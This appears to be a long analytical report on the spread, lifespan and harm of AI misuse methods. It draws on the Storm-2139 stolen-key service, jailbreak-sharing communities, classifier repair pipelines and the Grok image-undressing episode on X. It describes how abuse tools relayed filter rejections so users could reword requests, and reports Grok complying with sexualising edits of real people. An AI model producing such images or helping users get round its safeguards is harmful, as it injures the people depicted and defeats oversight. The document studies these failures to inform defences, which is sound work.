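Microsoft alleges that a group it calls Storm-2139 deliberately helped other people copy its method. The company sued the group's unidentified members under seal in December 2024, and the court in Virginia unsealed the complaint the following month, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). The judge let Microsoft seize a website it considered central to the operation, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The account that follows is Microsoft's, and no court had tested the allegations when the company made them.

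Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, providers and users. The creators built the tools. The providers modified and supplied them to customers, often with different tiers of service and payment. The users generated images, many of them sexual and depicting celebrities who had not consented. The group accessed the AI models with login keys stolen from Microsoft's paying customers, which also let it bypass any checks on customers' identities.

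Each role required a different amount of skill. The creators had to understand how Microsoft's service handled requests well enough to imitate a legitimate customer. The providers needed a supply of stolen keys and some ability to adapt software. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that three defendants each had their own version of the same program, one for Google's cloud service and two for the services of Microsoft and several other companies. So the creators' work had spread among people with some technical knowledge before it reached the customers.

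The users needed very little technical knowledge. According to Microsoft, the software had a simple interface so that "less sophisticated bad actors" could use stolen keys without writing code. Steven Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the sellers also supplied detailed instructions. Users probably still needed some trial and error, since the software showed them when Microsoft's filters had rejected a request, but a user who learned to reword a request had learned only a small part of what the creators knew.

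The number of people who used the service is much less certain. The amended complaint lists seven users. Microsoft says that four of them made abusive images and that the other three appeared not to have made anything that broke its rules. These seven are only the users Microsoft had identified, so the true number may be far higher. Someone emailed the company's lawyers a tip that mentioned more than 3,500 users of one of the proxies, the servers that passed on customers' requests. But Microsoft published the tip as an example of suspected members trying to blame one another, and did not confirm the figure. Even if the figure is correct, it shouldn't be treated as the number of people who did harm, because it may include users who, like those three, apparently made nothing forbidden.

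Microsoft also alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. Because so few users have been identified, that number suggests heavy use by each of them at least as much as wide copying. The case is strong evidence that a division of labour can remove the need for skill, but only weak evidence that many people then use the method.

A service like this is also harder to reproduce than a prompt. A million people can paste the same text, but users of a stolen key depend on an account that the company can close. Microsoft revoked the group's access when it discovered the scheme, according to Masada. To continue, the sellers would have had to steal more keys, and their customers would have had to wait until they did. Such a service is therefore easier to disrupt than a prompt that is already on a dozen websites, although its customers need even less skill.

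### Publishing and hoarding

Whether a method reaches people who might copy it depends first on what its finder does with it, and finders have reasons to publish. Academic researchers build their careers on publishing, and on sites where users vote on jailbreaks, a good one earns its author some recognition. Publication makes the second premise more likely to be true because it gives the method to people who could not have found it themselves. It also makes the first premise more likely to be true because it gives others more material for building new jailbreaks, as FAR.AI did.

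The main reason to hoard a method is that developers can read the same forums and fix what they find there. Shen and colleagues describe a group of jailbreak prompts that began on Discord and took 142 days to reach Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites, where the average was 23 days. In the accompanying comments, they found users explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Such secrecy makes the third premise more likely to be true, because the method may last longer, but it also means fewer people can copy it.

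A published jailbreak therefore has more users than a secret one but works for less time. Suppose that 5,000 people use a published jailbreak once a day and the developer stops it after four days, for a total of 20,000 uses. If 20 people keep the same jailbreak to themselves and use it once a day for 200 days, the total is 4,000. Multiplying the published jailbreak's 5,000 users by the secret one's 200 days would give a million uses, but the evidence on copying doesn't justify that figure. Secrecy limits the harm from automation much less than the harm from large numbers of users, because the 20 people could match the published jailbreak's total with five uses a day each, which is trivial with a script.

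The Discord prompts did eventually leak, so requests for secrecy among many strangers seem to delay copying without preventing it. This conclusion is tentative because methods that never leaked would not be in the data. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory and chose from among the largest. An unknown number of smaller, more careful groups may have kept their methods secret.

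Developers can try to influence whom a finder tells. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, with its non-disclosure agreement, in effect paid finders to tell only the company. Chen and colleagues suggest a compromise for systems that show people the attacks made against them. The operator could describe the technique without reproducing the text, or release the text only after the owner has repaired the defence. Anyone copying the attack would then have to reconstruct it, which takes some skill, though the researchers concede that people may still learn the technique from a summary. They have not tested either option.

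Someone who sells a method as a service gets some of the benefits of both choices, because they can reach many customers without telling them or the developer exactly how the method works. But the seller cannot easily hide the use itself, which leaves more evidence on the developer's own systems as the service gains customers and as each customer does more with it. Microsoft discovered the Storm-2139 scheme in late July 2024 after finding that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited content.

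## How long a copied method keeps working

The third premise is that a method keeps working long enough for other people to use it. Providers of hosted models, which run on the provider's own servers, can block many methods before then. Some companies have repaired weaknesses within about a day of learning of them. But a repair does not reach copies of an open-weight model, or users who have switched to another company. Published repair times also leave out the time before anyone notices the method, which probably matters more than how long the repair takes.

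### One repair for every user

Hotel locks, Schneier's example of a class break, are slow to repair. Schneier's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024) describes a technique that would let a hacker open several models of Saflok lock almost instantly. Saflok systems are on 3 million doors in 13,000 properties across 131 countries. Even if a perfect fix exists, the technique keeps working on each door until someone applies the fix there.

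A jailbreak prompt that one person discovers can work for every user of a hosted model because they all use the same system. For the same reason, the provider can block the prompt for everyone with a single fix, which applies from each user's next request. A saved jailbreak prompt can therefore stop working overnight.

The provider can change either the model or a classifier that screens its traffic. Piet, Chow and colleagues point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its own refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier is much smaller, so the provider can retrain it weekly or even daily.

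### From first use to repair

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor Technologies updates a classifier it supplies to other businesses. AI systems have done most of this work since April 2026. Staff confirm each new threat and take over if the automated process fails.

| Step | Time at Sangfor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
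| Notice the method | No figure | Few people use it, or they disguise their purpose |
| Confirm it and gather examples | About 2 hours | The examples do not represent the method well |
| Generate and check training data | About 8 hours | The data cover the original method but not its variants |
| Train the classifier | About 6 hours, or 14 with a correction stage | The classifier learns to block harmless requests too |
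| Test and release it | No separate figure | The classifier has become worse at stopping older attacks |

The timed steps add up to 16 hours, or 24 with the correction stage. The same work took Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours by hand. Before release, the new classifier must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The score reflects both missed attacks and false alarms.

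Sangfor faced 15 new threats between April and June 2026, and the automated process closed 14 of them. Staff took over the other after the process failed twice. It was an attack in a language for which the AI systems generated poor training data. The process handles only single requests and single exchanges, so these results don't show whether it would work against jailbreaks that unfold over a long conversation.

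These are the company's own figures, and three of the six threats that Ming and colleagues document in detail were new kinds of harmful content, not jailbreaks. More importantly, the time is counted only from when someone notices the threat. The same is true of a repair that OpenAI reported in September 2025. OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, within one business day of hearing about them from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These were security flaws that an outsider could exploit against the agent, not a jailbreak for misuse. The centre had already worked out how to exploit them and then reported them, which a hostile user would not do.

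A provider can also search its own traffic for jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues tested a monitor that starts from answers that look harmful, separates the suspected jailbreak from the accompanying request, and tries that jailbreak on ten other harmful requests. The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a jailbreak, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for each jailbreak it catches. The researchers therefore suggest using it to alert human analysts, and doubt that it is accurate enough for retraining a classifier automatically.

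They expect such a monitor to miss some first uses of a jailbreak but to catch it soon after it becomes common. A jailbreak that only a few people know could last much longer. Sangfor's system, for example, looks for unfamiliar kinds of harmful content by grouping unusual conversations, and staff see a group only when it has at least 30 conversations. Under a rule like that, staff would never notice someone who used a private method a dozen times.

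### What a delay costs

How much use a method gets before the repair depends on how fast it spreads. Suppose, purely for illustration, that use starts at 10 a day and doubles every 3 days. The total number of uses after *t* days is

$$C(t) = \int_0^t 10 \cdot 2^{s/3}\,ds = \frac{30}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/3} - 1\right)$$

People will have used the method about 130 times if the provider stops it on day 6, and about 2,700 times if the provider stops it on day 18. Tripling the delay multiplies the use by about 21, whereas at a constant 10 uses a day, tripling the delay would only triple the use. While a method is spreading, extra days also bring extra users, but the formula for total harm multiplies the number of users by the number of days as if the two were independent.

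By the same arithmetic, if the provider notices the method on day 5, a 16-hour repair limits the total to about 120 uses and a 90-hour repair to about 280. If the provider doesn't notice until day 14, the totals are about 1,240 and 2,570. Automating the repair roughly halves the number of uses in either case, but noticing nine days sooner cuts it by about nine-tenths.

Real methods spread less regularly. Shen and colleagues' records of sharing can't show how quickly the use of a method doubles. Growth must also stop once a method reaches most of the people who want it, and many methods barely spread. If a method never gets beyond two accounts, as was typical of the small groups in that collection, the harm from a delay is roughly proportional to its length.

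How much delay is acceptable depends partly on how long the harm takes to carry out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse below a chosen limit. The developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. It keeps looking for jailbreaks after release, and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. If the risk is still heading towards the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

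Clymer and colleagues then simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk passes the limit three months later, because novices need a long time to turn the model's help into large-scale harm. A response within one month would therefore be fast enough. But the three-month figure depends on illustrative inputs, and the researchers describe the one-month period as arbitrary. They concede that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

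### Variants of a blocked method

A repair that blocks only the exact text of a jailbreak does little, since users can change a few words. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence can generalise from a single example. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model generate 1,000 similar ones per strategy as training data. The best defence, a retrained classifier, cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the defender had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Without the generated examples, the two sets of attacks together succeeded 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with them.

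A 15-fold reduction is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. A variant that worked 60% of the time before the repair would work 4% of the time afterwards, so a script that made 50 attempts would still succeed about twice on average. However, the provider could notice the many failed attempts. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid repair may not be enough on its own where a single answer can cause substantial harm.

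The researchers had also prepared the variants in advance. They acknowledge that an attacker who studies the new defence may do better, and UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the same.

Getting past a stronger safeguard sometimes makes the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that could evade an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2%, to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But providers cannot count on such a loss, because the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce performance less, and the jailbreak that OpenAI tested on Sol caused almost no reduction.

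Over months, new jailbreaks also replace old ones, and a classifier that nobody updates misses more of them. Piet and colleagues measured this with about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month's data and set it to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, 5.5% nine months later, and about 4% over the whole period. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own labels, it missed 0.3%, which was as good as retraining it on human labels.

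Retraining worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed gradually. The researchers also tried two automated attacks unlike any in the data. The retrained classifier caught only 10% of the successful attempts from one attack and 14% from the other, while the monitor that starts from harmful answers caught 51% and 79%. The researchers assumed throughout that attackers do not know about the classifier or try to evade it, so the results apply better to people who casually copy jailbreaks than to determined attackers.

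The gradual change may be partly a result of how the researchers built the data. Because they had no record of how often people used each jailbreak, they simulated use from votes on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors rated jailbreaks. About 3,000 of their prompts came from this simulation, which covered 76 distinct jailbreaks. They assumed that novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to total votes, because popular ones are the easiest to find, and that experienced users choose the ones whose votes are rising fastest. Each simulated use had an equal chance of coming from either kind of user.

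Vote totals change slowly, so the simulated novices keep returning to older, popular jailbreaks, which makes the classifier's task easier. The researchers also treated the day a jailbreak's votes peaked as the day it appeared and discarded the earlier votes, so the data cannot show how quickly use grows in the first days, when a delay in stopping it may do the most harm. Still, the assumption about novices is plausible, and if it is right, a provider can stop most casual copying by blocking the few most popular jailbreaks, though experienced users would already be moving on to newer ones.

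### Refusals of harmless requests

A provider could block most variants by refusing everything that resembles a known jailbreak, but this would also turn away ordinary users. Among requests written in one new jailbreak style, Sangfor's original classifier blocked 97% of the harmful ones but also 67% of the harmless ones. The update mainly reduced the share of harmless requests blocked, which fell to 1.7%, while the share of harmful requests blocked rose slightly to 98%.

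All five defences that Peng and colleagues tested increased refusals of harmless requests, though the retrained classifier did so only slightly. Even a small increase affects many requests on a popular chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues report that the earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, while the new version flagged 0.05% in a trial. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, those rates would mean 380,000 and 50,000 refusals, some of them presumably correct.

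The new version was also harder to jailbreak. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no participant found a jailbreak that consistently got highly detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but only with substantial effort. These are Anthropic's own results and cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Still, they weaken the objection that a provider can keep up with jailbreaks only by making its model much less useful to everyone else.

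### Copies and providers that a repair does not reach

None of this stops people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, since they can keep the old version when the developer releases a corrected one. In the growth model, this means the provider never stops the method. It keeps working for as long as people have the files and the hardware to run them.

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them, and that company can put a classifier in front of the model and update the classifier as any other provider can. The company, not the model's developer, decides whether to do this. A user who dislikes the result can switch to another host or, if the model is small enough, run it at home.

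A method that works permanently may still do limited harm. A copied model can help only with what it is already capable of, plus whatever users add through further training. The advantage it gives attackers may shrink as people prepare for the attacks it makes possible and as other tools become equally capable. The harm therefore depends more on how soon open-weight models match the best hosted ones than on how fast anyone can repair a classifier.

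After a hosted model is repaired, its users can also try another provider, where the same method may still work. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models and found that a jailbreak was more likely to work on a second model if it was strong on the first and the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly. If the old method fails on the second model, a user may find a new one or need none at all, and FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that finding one is far cheaper on some models than on others.

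How much a repair reduces total harm depends on how many blocked users move to another model and how much that model helps them. If 60% of them move to a model that helps them half as much, the repair still reduces the harm by 70%. If all of them move to an equally useful model, the repair barely reduces the harm. This is more likely for phishing emails, which many models can write, than for a task that only the most capable models do well.

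Repairs can also spread between providers. A classifier is separate from the model it protects, and Peng and colleagues started from the same classifier to defend three different models. One company could therefore retrain its own classifier on examples of a jailbreak that another company discovered. This helps only if the company receiving the examples screens its traffic and wants to block the requests.

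## When repeated use adds up to large harm

A method can spread widely and keep working for months without causing much harm. The fourth premise is that enough people want the harm and use the method to cause it, and the fifth is that the method lets them do harm they could not otherwise have done. Both premises were very probably true of the sexualised images of real people that users of the social network X made with Grok in December 2025 and January 2026. They are much less certain for biological weapons. In a large laboratory trial, novices who could use the AI models of mid-2025 completed the core of the work no more often than novices who had only the internet.

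### Four factors that multiply

The earlier formula for total harm began with the number of people who use a method. Splitting that number in two makes the fourth and fifth premises easier to test:

$$H = W \times a \times q \times u$$

Here *W* is the number of people who want the harm and obtain the method, and *a* is the share of them who use it. *q* is the average number of times each user succeeds, given every other obstacle. If each user tries only once, *q* is the chance of success. As before, *u* is the uplift per success.

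Suppose 100,000 people want to commit a certain kind of fraud and obtain a jailbreak that helps with it. A fifth of them use it, half of those succeed once, and each success takes $1,000 from a victim who would otherwise have lost nothing. The added harm is 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $10 million.

If the same people would have taken $990 from each victim anyway, using an ordinary template letter, the uplift is $10 per success and the added harm falls to $100,000. The jailbreak is just as popular, and a newspaper could still truthfully report 10,000 AI-assisted frauds with losses of $10 million. A low chance of success would also reduce the added harm. If banks stopped all but one in a thousand of the 20,000 users, there would be 20 thefts and at most $20,000 in added harm.

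Multiplying averages like this is accurate only if the factors are unrelated, and often they aren't. For example, the people most likely to succeed at fraud are experienced fraudsters, who need AI's help least. If they account for most of the successes, the true total is lower than the product of the averages.

### Harms that add up and harms that happen once

Fraud and abusive images are additive harms. Each successful use of a method hurts somebody, so the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of successes, and halving the method's use roughly halves the harm. People also notice these harms quickly, because investigators soon have hundreds or thousands of cases to count.

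A biological weapon is different, because almost every attempt would fail and a single success could be a catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 people try to build one and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The at-least-one formula gives a probability of about 1% that somebody succeeds. If a success would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is about 10,000, even though most likely nobody would die.

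A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety. If each person's chance of success tripled, the probability of a catastrophe would rise to about 3%, so a provider would probably still observe nothing. By contrast, when harms are additive, a provider can wait for the first cases and react to them.

The two kinds of harm also differ in how small a factor must be to make the risk negligible. A 1 in 100,000 chance of success would be small enough for almost any fraud, but not for a weapons project, because a success would do so much harm.

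### How the request spread on X

Grok has a public account on X, which belongs to the same company. A user can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. According to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP, complaints began after the company added an image-editing button just before Christmas 2025. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, reports that requests to undress people increased throughout December.

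Users did not need a jailbreak because, as AI Forensics points out, plain requests such as "put her in a bikini" were enough. The first three premises were therefore true from the start, because anyone could find and use the method, and the company did not stop it for about two weeks. The case is good evidence of demand for a free and easy method, but weak evidence of how many people would have bothered with a jailbreak.

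The design of X also made imitation easy, because anyone who read a thread could see both the wording of a request and the image it produced. Bouchaud (2026) analyzed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, the first report from AI Forensics. About 95% of the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post. Under one young person's photograph, Bouchaud found five requests from other users, ranging from insulting to sexual, and Grok had complied with all of them.

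Victims in Tensor Trust had proof that an attack worked, and on X every bystander had the same proof.

On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

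The timing suggests but does not prove that Musk made a known trick popular. Press coverage was also growing, the editing button was new, and nobody has traced which users had seen which posts.

### How many images

The total of 4.4 million includes harmless images. To estimate how many were sexualised, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images from the first week of January. One model identified images containing women, and the other classified them as sexual or not. After checking a selection by hand, the reporters estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

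The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. The group classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of all the images made in that period. It classed 101 as sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

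The two totals differ mainly because the group also counted men and children, covered two more days and used a broad definition that included any image of a person in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error matters little for the larger total, since a random sample of this size would put it within about 30,000 of the true number. It matters more for children, where the 101 cases in the sample are compatible with about 19,000 to 28,000 images. These margins do not cover mistakes by the software that classified the images.

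Some users altered pictures of themselves, as Musk did, and neither estimate separates those from images made without consent. The group also has a history of conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over earlier research and lost in the first court. But the newspaper's separate analysis produced a figure of the same order of magnitude, so the true number is unlikely to have been only in the thousands.

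One early count looks much lower. Indicator, a news site, reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, whereas Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, reports thousands an hour. The newspaper's 1.8 million images over nine days average about 8,300 an hour, which fits Nolan's figure.

### Paid access, then a block for everyone

The company first restricted the feature to paying users and later blocked it for everyone, but it took both steps only on X. The dates in the following table come mostly from AI Forensics and from Mann (2026), *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, which describes the response of Ofcom, Britain's media regulator.

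| Date in January 2026 | Response | Whom it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | French authorities open an investigation; Musk warns users who make illegal content that they will face consequences | Nobody directly |
| 5 | Ofcom gives X until 9 January to explain what it has done to protect users | Nobody directly |
| 8–9 | X limits Grok's image creation and editing to paying subscribers | Non-paying users, on X only |
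| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | Users in those two countries |
| 14 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing | All users, on X only |

Restricting the feature to subscribers was a crude per-actor control. According to DW, the company said it did this to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, and payment does help identify the person behind an account. But paying for a subscription doesn't show that a user has good intentions, and Futurism (2026) pointed out that subscribers could still make the same images.

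AI Forensics found that users with verified status, which X sells with its subscriptions, made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If these users had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%, from an average of about 490,000 images a day to about 108,000, which is still about three times the average of 35,000 a day before Musk's post. The real fall may have been smaller if other users subscribed to regain access, or larger if some users lost interest. Conger and colleagues report only that the number of images fell significantly.

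The block announced on 14 January applied to subscribers too. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it had "implemented technological measures" against such edits. The company also kept its earlier paid-only rule. According to AI Forensics, people in minimal attire appeared in about half of Grok's images in late December but in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. The announcement came on the evening of the 14th, so X had probably begun to apply the block a little earlier.

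Of every 100 images before the restrictions, about 53 showed people in minimal attire. If the paid-only rule cut all kinds of images by 78%, about 12 of those 53 would have remained, and the block would then have reduced the 12 to about 2. On these assumptions, each step removed roughly four-fifths of the images that remained. The paid-only rule, which is the per-actor control, removed more images because it came first.

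Per-actor controls did better here than the sixth premise suggests, although the calculation assumes that subscribers and other users wanted the same things. The calculation also makes the paid-only rule look more effective than it would be against people who commit fraud for a living, because they would pay the fee. Most of the users the rule excluded were casual ones deterred by a small fee.

The block for everyone was a request-level safeguard that left the company's systems still able to produce the images. Grok's separate app and website continued to do so, and AI Forensics found that users could get far more explicit material there than on X, including full nudity. According to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), the app had also remained free when X began to charge.

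Even on X, the block was incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*, the reporter Molla describes editing an image without a subscription after the announcement.

Nobody seems to have counted how many users moved from X to the app. If many did, the fall on X overstates the reduction in harm. However, other users cannot learn what to ask for from images made in private, and the person depicted is less likely to come across them. Moving the activity out of public view probably slowed its spread, even where people continued it.

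Regulators took much longer than the company. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Ofcom was still deciding in October 2026 whether X had broken the law. The article also reports new restrictions on pornographic content for British users of the separate Grok service. Digital Policy Alert reports that Ofcom had no power under existing law to investigate that service's creation of illegal images.

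The European Union banned AI systems that undress people without their consent, but the ban took effect only on 2 December 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that the EU's existing rules for large platforms should already have helped to prevent the episode. But users made millions of images in the first nine days of January's surge, long before any regulator could have completed an investigation under either law.

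### What Grok added

The available comparisons suggest that Grok's users added substantially to the sexualised images of real people that earlier tools were already producing. Had they added little, that would be an objection to the fifth premise. Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Each of those videos probably did more harm than a picture of someone in a swimsuit, but Grok produced more than 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days as the forum had videos.

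The message board 4chan gives a better idea of what people could get without a convenient tool. Its users ask each other to make sexual images, and somebody has to agree to do the work. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of these exchanges, counted 16,876 requests, three-quarters of them for images of people who were not celebrities. Only 22.6% of the requests received a matching response. If a system like Grok had met every request, the number fulfilled would have been more than four times as high.

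That calculation leaves out people who would never have visited such a board. They probably account for most of the increase on X, where the tool was free and appeared on a site they already used. Some of Grok's users may previously have used private "nudify" apps, whose output outsiders can't count, but there were probably too few of them to explain a fourteenfold rise within days.

Publishing the images also caused harm that a private tool would not have caused. Women found the images in replies to their own photographs, and many images stayed online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January.

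In Tensor Trust, by contrast, receiving a working attack did not turn inactive players into attackers. The figures for X count images, not people, so existing users may account for part of the increase on X. But a likely explanation for the difference is that asking Grok took no effort and looked normal. Users could see thousands of others doing the same, including the site's owner, and hardly anyone appeared to face consequences.

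Few other harms have these advantages. Someone who wants help with malware has to work in private, may need a jailbreak, and usually knows the act is a crime. A complicated project also takes many requests, which gives the provider more chances to notice. The speed at which the images spread is therefore closer to an upper limit for human-induced harms than to a typical rate.

### A laboratory trial of uplift

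Researchers cannot let people build biological weapons to measure how much AI helps, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) used legal tasks instead. Between June and August 2025, the study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions each and received goals and safety training, but no instructions for the work itself.

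The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. They did not need a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, so the trial tests the fifth premise fairly directly. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

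Too few people in either group finished for a reliable comparison, so this result does not prove that AI was useless. The researchers designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Across the last four tasks, it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

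Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before seeing the results. They estimated that AI increased the chance of success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that runs from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

Several observations help explain why the benefit was not larger. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching them. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that they were missing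 out.

How much a 1.4-fold increase matters depends on the harm. In the earlier example, 1,000 people each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of building a weapon that would kill a million. If AI raised each person's chance 1.4-fold, the probability of at least one success would rise from 1.0% to 1.4%, and expected deaths would rise by about 4,000. Across the interval, the change ranges from about 2,600 fewer expected deaths to about 16,000 more. All the inputs except the uplift are invented, so these figures only illustrate how a modest uplift can matter a great deal when one success is a catastrophe.

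The estimate for one task also may not apply to a whole project. In Hong and colleagues' model, the estimated improvement for completing the whole core sequence is only 1.32-fold. If AI improved each of three necessary steps 1.4-fold and the steps were independent, the combined improvement would be about 2.7-fold. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

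The trial may understate the present uplift for two main reasons. First, more capable models than those it tested have appeared since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Second, the participants were novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training are better at noticing wrong answers and asking useful questions. If so, the largest uplift may go to people with some skill, who are also more likely to succeed. Multiplying averages would then make the total look too low, the opposite of the error in the fraud example.

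### A small share of a very large number

A common objection to the fourth premise is that almost no one with access to an AI system misuses it. The Grok episode supports this claim, but it also shows that a very small share of users can do large harm. In Bouchaud's sample, 8,500 users had requested 20,000 images, or about 2.4 each. At that rate, the estimated 3 million sexualised images would have come from about 1.3 million people, or about a quarter of one per cent of X's more than 500 million users.

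The true share was probably smaller, because a sample misses many of each user's images. If the average was 20 images each, 150,000 people, or 0.03% of users, could have made them all. On either assumption, well under 1% of the people on X made millions of sexualised images.

The standard reply to the objection, that a small share of a very large number can be enough, is therefore correct for harms that add up and are easy to commit, but weaker for catastrophes. Suppose that one in ten million of a chatbot's billion weekly users wants to build a biological weapon, and that ten of those 100 people obtain a jailbreak and try. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success with the chatbot's help, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If that help made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it accounts for less than a third of this probability.

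If AI instead raised each attempt's chance of success to 1 in 1,000, the same ten people would create a 1% risk, nearly all of it due to the AI. For harms of this kind, the argument depends less on how many people copy a method than on how much the method helps the few who want to use it.

The total number of users can also be a poor guide to harm, because the percentage who want to do harm isn't fixed. If a chatbot gains another 100 million users who want help with homework and emails, the number who want to build a weapon may hardly change. On X, the number of images rose fourteenfold within days, though the number of people on the site can't have changed much.

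## Controls on individual users

The sixth premise, that controls on individual users cannot keep pace with a method many people have copied, is probably false as a general claim. If a harm takes many requests and the provider can recognise the method, catching one user may let it stop nearly all the others. But the provider also has to keep out the people it bans, and in 2026 at least one banned operator returned within days.

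### What each control needs

Controls on individual users depend heavily on one another. A ban has little effect if the user can open another account, and the police can do little without the user's name.

| Control | What the provider does | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Asks for a passport or similar proof | Proof that is hard to forge, and accounts that are hard to steal or lend |
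| Vetted access | Gives risky capabilities only to users it has approved | A way to judge applicants, and approved users who keep others out |
| Rate limit | Caps how much one account can do in a given time | A harm that takes many requests, and few accounts per person |
| Monitoring with human review | Uses software to flag suspicious requests, which staff then read | Stored conversations, and staff who can tell misuse from ordinary work |
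| Ban | Closes the account | A way to recognise the same person under another name |
| Referral to police | Reports the user to the authorities | A known identity, and a willingness to report early enough |

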